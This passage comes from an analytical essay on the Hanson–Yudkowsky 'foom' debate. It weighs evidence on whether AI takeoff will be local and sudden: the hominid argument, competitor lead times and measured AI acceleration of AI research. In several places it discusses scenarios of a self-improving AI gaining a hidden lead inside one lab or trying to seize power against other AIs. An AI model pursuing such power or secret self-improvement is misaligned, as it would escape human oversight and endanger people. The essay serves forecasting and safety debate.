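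Each conceded a point. Hanson agreed that a faster rise in one AI's ability makes a local takeoff more likely if everything else continues at the same speed. Yudkowsky brought up a claim that a firm whose brain copies ran 10% faster would soon own the market, then accepted that this would not happen in practice because markets are inefficient. He cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst took ten years to close. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.

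In a write-up a few days later, Hanson said that running on silicon and being able to edit its own code shouldn't count as an advantage for any one AI, because every competing team would have them too. He also cited EURISKO, a program whose architecture Yudkowsky admired, but which had led its author, Doug Lenat, to conclude that the main obstacle was a lack of content. Lenat's conclusion is fair evidence about what held back AI at the time, but weaker evidence about an AI good enough to look for new architectures itself.

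Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that farming and industry were Hanson's "one true analogy" and that he had never been able to talk Hanson out of it. Hanson denied this in his 2013 post. He granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be new and could make a difference, but he thought they were unlikely to cause a foom because so many other new things had failed to change the growth rate.

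### Hanson since then

Hanson has kept to this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he expected intelligence to improve through lots of little things, as organisms and industries do. He also said he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved performance, which could be evidence against his view.

In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson said that the spread of an innovation usually matters more for growth than its invention, and that small parts of the world can't easily grow much faster than the whole. Shapira argued afterwards that a single large AI could pass an idea between its parts in under a millisecond, and so get the benefits of spreading ideas without sharing them with anyone else. He added that shared growth has never included everyone, since apes gained nothing from human growth and horses stopped benefiting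 once people no longer needed them for transport.

Hanson expected billions of AIs at similar levels, with different owners, to resist any one of them that tried to seize power. He gave a disastrous foom less than a 1% chance because about seven things would have to go wrong, including other AIs failing to notice in time. Seven 50% chances multiply to 0.8% only if they are independent. If one AI became far more capable than everything else, several of the other failures would become likely too.

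He also thought people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, and planned to watch for a rise in the share of jobs that AI does. Such a rise would give useful warning of a shared takeoff, but a local one might happen inside one company before it showed up in employment figures.

### The lead between AI developers today

Today's AI industry is a partial test of Hanson's claim. No company is alone at the frontier. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow behind them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models on one index for 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

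*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. By 3 December 2026, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

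Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

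A lead of three to ten months is small by the standards of most industries, so these figures support Hanson's view for firms as they are now. They don't show how the followers catch up. Followers must do some copying, but they can also make the same discovery independently or buy the same chips.

But these gaps are between public models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a lab keeps a model to itself for three months before release, a rival that trails the public version by three months is six months behind. This hidden part of the lead matters most for foom, because a self-improving AI could do much of its improving before anyone outside the lab had seen it.

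The same delay also matters more as progress speeds up. Hanson himself said in 2011 that a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. (Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so this gap has been closing.) If the length doubled every week instead, a 4.4-month lead would let closed models handle tasks about half a million times as long. To keep the ratio at 1.74, open models would have to trail by less than six days.

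Rivals might keep up if AIs did the copying too. Software is easy to duplicate, and an AI could study a competitor's product much faster than a team of engineers can. But the leader's AI would also be doing research, and some of this is already happening. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* A rival that downloads the leader's older model doesn't get the newer one that is already working on its successor. It is still unknown whether copying would speed up as much as discovery, because today's gaps between leaders and rivals come from an industry in which people still do much of both.

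## Whether the rise of humans predicts a jump in AI

In the 2008 dialogue, Skeptic asks why hominids should be so much better than chimpanzees at building on each other's ideas, and Believer offers several possible answers without choosing one. Later writers on takeoff made an argument that doesn't depend on which answer is right. If small differences between ape and human brains had huge effects, small changes in AI may too. By the end of 2021, people were calling this the hominid variation argument and citing the dialogue as an example.

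### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky gave the strongest version in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), a long paper that fills chapter 62 of the e-book. With a point about genes that he made again in 2021, it goes roughly like this:

1. Hominid brains about tripled in size over a few million years.
2. Brain tissue is expensive. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging it unless the extra tissue paid for itself in survival or offspring.
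3. So, as Believer argues in the dialogue, extra brain was still worth having, and evolution did not need longer and longer for each new step. Returns on a better mind can't have been falling steeply.
4. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them, so a human brain can't be very different in design from a chimpanzee's.
5. That modest difference separates an animal that uses simple tools from one that builds nuclear power stations.
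6. The search space of minds therefore has places where a small improvement in design brings an enormous gain in ability, and AI developers may come across one.

The weak point is the inference from how many offspring hominids had to how well they could think. Growing brains suggest that cleverer hominids left more descendants, but a small advantage over close rivals can lead to many more descendants, just as a runner who is 1% faster may win every race. If hominids were mostly competing with each other, selection could have kept favouring bigger brains even while each addition brought less new ability than the last. So the case for a jump rests mainly on the enormous practical difference between humans and chimpanzees.

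### Christiano's reply: the target changed

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, tried to explain the difference away in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution selected for survival and reproduction in the wild, and technological ability hardly mattered to either until late in the hominid line. In his view, evolution makes steady progress on whatever it selects for, but other traits can change very quickly once they start to matter.

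If a breeder selected dogs for speed for a hundred generations and then for sense of smell, a graph of their sense of smell would stay flat for a long time and then shoot up, without any breakthrough by the breeder. Christiano thought the graph of hominid technology had this shape because what evolution selected for had also changed. But developers select AI for usefulness all the way through, so he expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He also argued that if the ability to learn anything is very valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first AI to have it will be weaker than a human.

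He added that the prior plausibility of his explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. As a made-up example, suppose that if intelligence is smooth, there was still a one in four chance that evolution would change its target and leave a record that looks like a jump. Even if jumpy intelligence were certain to leave such a record, seeing it would multiply the odds of jumpiness by at most four. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 31%. Someone who thinks the chance is much lower than one in four can move further.

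Christiano also proposed a test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, since doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly in a chat they later made public. He accepted that evolution hadn't been selecting for general ability, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for it. He even found it very plausible that the first AI with general ability would be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain.

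But he thought a change in evolution's target, as Christiano proposed, could explain only why human intelligence arrived late, not why it extended to so many subjects at once. Selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans happened to produce a brain that could also master nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a few extra genes on a chimpanzee-like design were enough to make all of these subjects learnable, so there must be such a design to find.

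This seems to me the better half of Yudkowsky's reply.

Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then looks for reasons to set aside the exceptions. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the effect on the world, and that he knew of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. The Amazon example is weaker than it looks. Customers who can choose the best shop have little reason to use the second best, so one firm can take most of a market without any sudden improvement in shops.

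Christiano and Yudkowsky also argued about when a new optimiser overtakes the old one, the subject of the dialogue. Christiano said that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are, and that expecting otherwise was like predicting infinitely fast cultural evolution. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. If intelligence sped up continuously, there must have been such a time, but it may have been too short to matter to anyone watching over millions of years.

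### What each brain lost at death

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a different explanation of the rise of humans. He estimated that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates to itself in a 20-year generation, or about two a second, while evolution updates the genes once. Before cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from the last and adds to that knowledge, almost everything a brain had learned was lost at death.

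Culture let people pass on much more of what they learned to the next generation, when almost none of it had been passed on before. As a crude illustration, if children kept only one in a million of their parents' learning updates, they would still inherit 1,200 for every one that evolution made. Human ability could then rise sharply without any remarkable improvement in the brain. Pope argued that AI training has no similar barrier to remove. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, and each new model learns from what people have already written.

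Pope's explanation answers Yudkowsky's point about nuclear physics better than Christiano's does, because no single brain worked out nuclear physics. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the hominid brain had needed some further "cognitive tech", which spread quickly because it required no new brainware. But Pope's explanation still requires some change in the brain that made culture possible, and if that change was small, it still had an enormous effect. Pope can accept this and still deny that the same gain is available to AI.

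AI may also have a blocked channel, though. A model that works something out during a task doesn't normally change its own weights, so what it learned may stay in its notes unless developers train on the record. An AI that could keep learning stably from its own work, without people choosing what it learns, could build on its discoveries as human cultures do and share them among thousands of copies. This would be an opening comparable to the one Pope describes.

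The most likely objection is that this channel is already partly open. Developers can train a new model on an older one's successful work, and better notes or longer memory would gradually open the channel further. Unlike hominids, AI has engineers looking for ways to preserve what each model learns. This makes a sudden opening less likely, though the engineers could still find one method that works much better than all the others.

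### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in 2025 that the sudden change will come from a different kind of AI than language models. He didn't expect language models, which learn mostly by imitating human text, to reach superintelligence. He expected somebody to find a learning method closer to the brain's, with a fairly simple core, and then to need very little further research to get from an unimpressive program to superintelligence.

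Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI should come first and already be very useful. Byrnes answers that language models are useful while still weak in many ways because they imitate people. An AI that had to work things out for itself might be useless, and so attract little money or attention, until it was nearly good enough to surpass people. Developers do select for usefulness, but on this account that would lead them to keep improving language models and neglect the design that could surpass people.

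The argument depends on a method that nobody has demonstrated. The human brain is good evidence that some such method exists, but weaker evidence that it would go from useless to superhuman so quickly. As language models improve, a new method also has to outperform stronger systems. But if language models can do AI research, they may find the method themselves.

### AI's record up to 2025

By 2021 there was some evidence from AI itself, as well as from the comparison with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky told Christiano that AI progress from 2015 to 2020 had favored his side over Hanson's even more than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". He was referring to AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Deep learning, the training of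 large neural networks, had produced broad abilities earlier and with simpler methods than he had argued in his debate with Hanson.

This fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that progress would come from gathering many separate pieces of content. It isn't a clear success for Yudkowsky either, since he hadn't predicted it, and Christiano thought that forecasts based on Yudkowsky's views would have been "much more wrong than right". People improved these systems with new methods, more data and more computing power, rather than the systems rewriting their own brainware.

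Go is probably Yudkowsky's best case among them. A week later, Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had been about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed this to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind, which built both programs, took it up. He argued that it is easier to leap ahead in a neglected field, and that developers would be spending enormous sums on AI by the time it could transform the world. Yudkowsky responded to this sort of argument by saying that Christiano could always find a reason why a jump didn't count.

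In programming, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up coding a great deal before anything more drastic happened. Progress since then has looked much like that. Greenblatt (August 2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. He saw no very large jumps, even though several companies had finished training runs much bigger than the one for GPT-4.

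### AI that speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence on takeoff came in November 2026 from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

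The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

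Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research output grows with the square root of labour when that computing power is fixed, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster algorithms must improve, she estimates that doubling the pace takes four to nine times the labour.

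Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the real figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Skeptic was right to expect diminishing returns, since ten times the labour produces only about twice the progress. But diminishing returns can still be large enough to sustain an intelligence explosion, if each improvement in AI adds enough new labour to produce the next one.

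In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

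### Fast, sudden or local

None of this requires a jump. One of the simpler methods that Lifland and colleagues use assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without further acceleration, and it reaches their superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. In Christiano's view, smooth progress can also be very fast. He suggested in 2021 that once AI had doubled the pace of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year.

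In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. That would probably fail his own test for a gradual takeoff, because world output would not have time to double over four years first. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that this doubling would not come first, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI from showing up in economic growth until very late. AI's capabilities could therefore improve smoothly even if its effect on the economy is abrupt.

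It is harder to tell from outside whether AI's abilities have recently jumped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could fit a single step up at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. When he includes Anthropic's internal models, the data look like acceleration instead. This is evidence against one big step, though we can't infer much about what happens later from a few months of data from one company.

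Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

One project could pull ahead without any jump. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and then doubles its pace while the rival keeps its old pace. After a year, the rival will need another sixteen months to get to where the leader is. If the rival also doubles its pace, but six months after the leader did, it will be only five months behind.

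How soon rivals catch up depends partly on how much information leaks, a factor Hanson emphasised. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks some of its lead depends on secrecy. But Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon builds a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal its training method and might even get the model.
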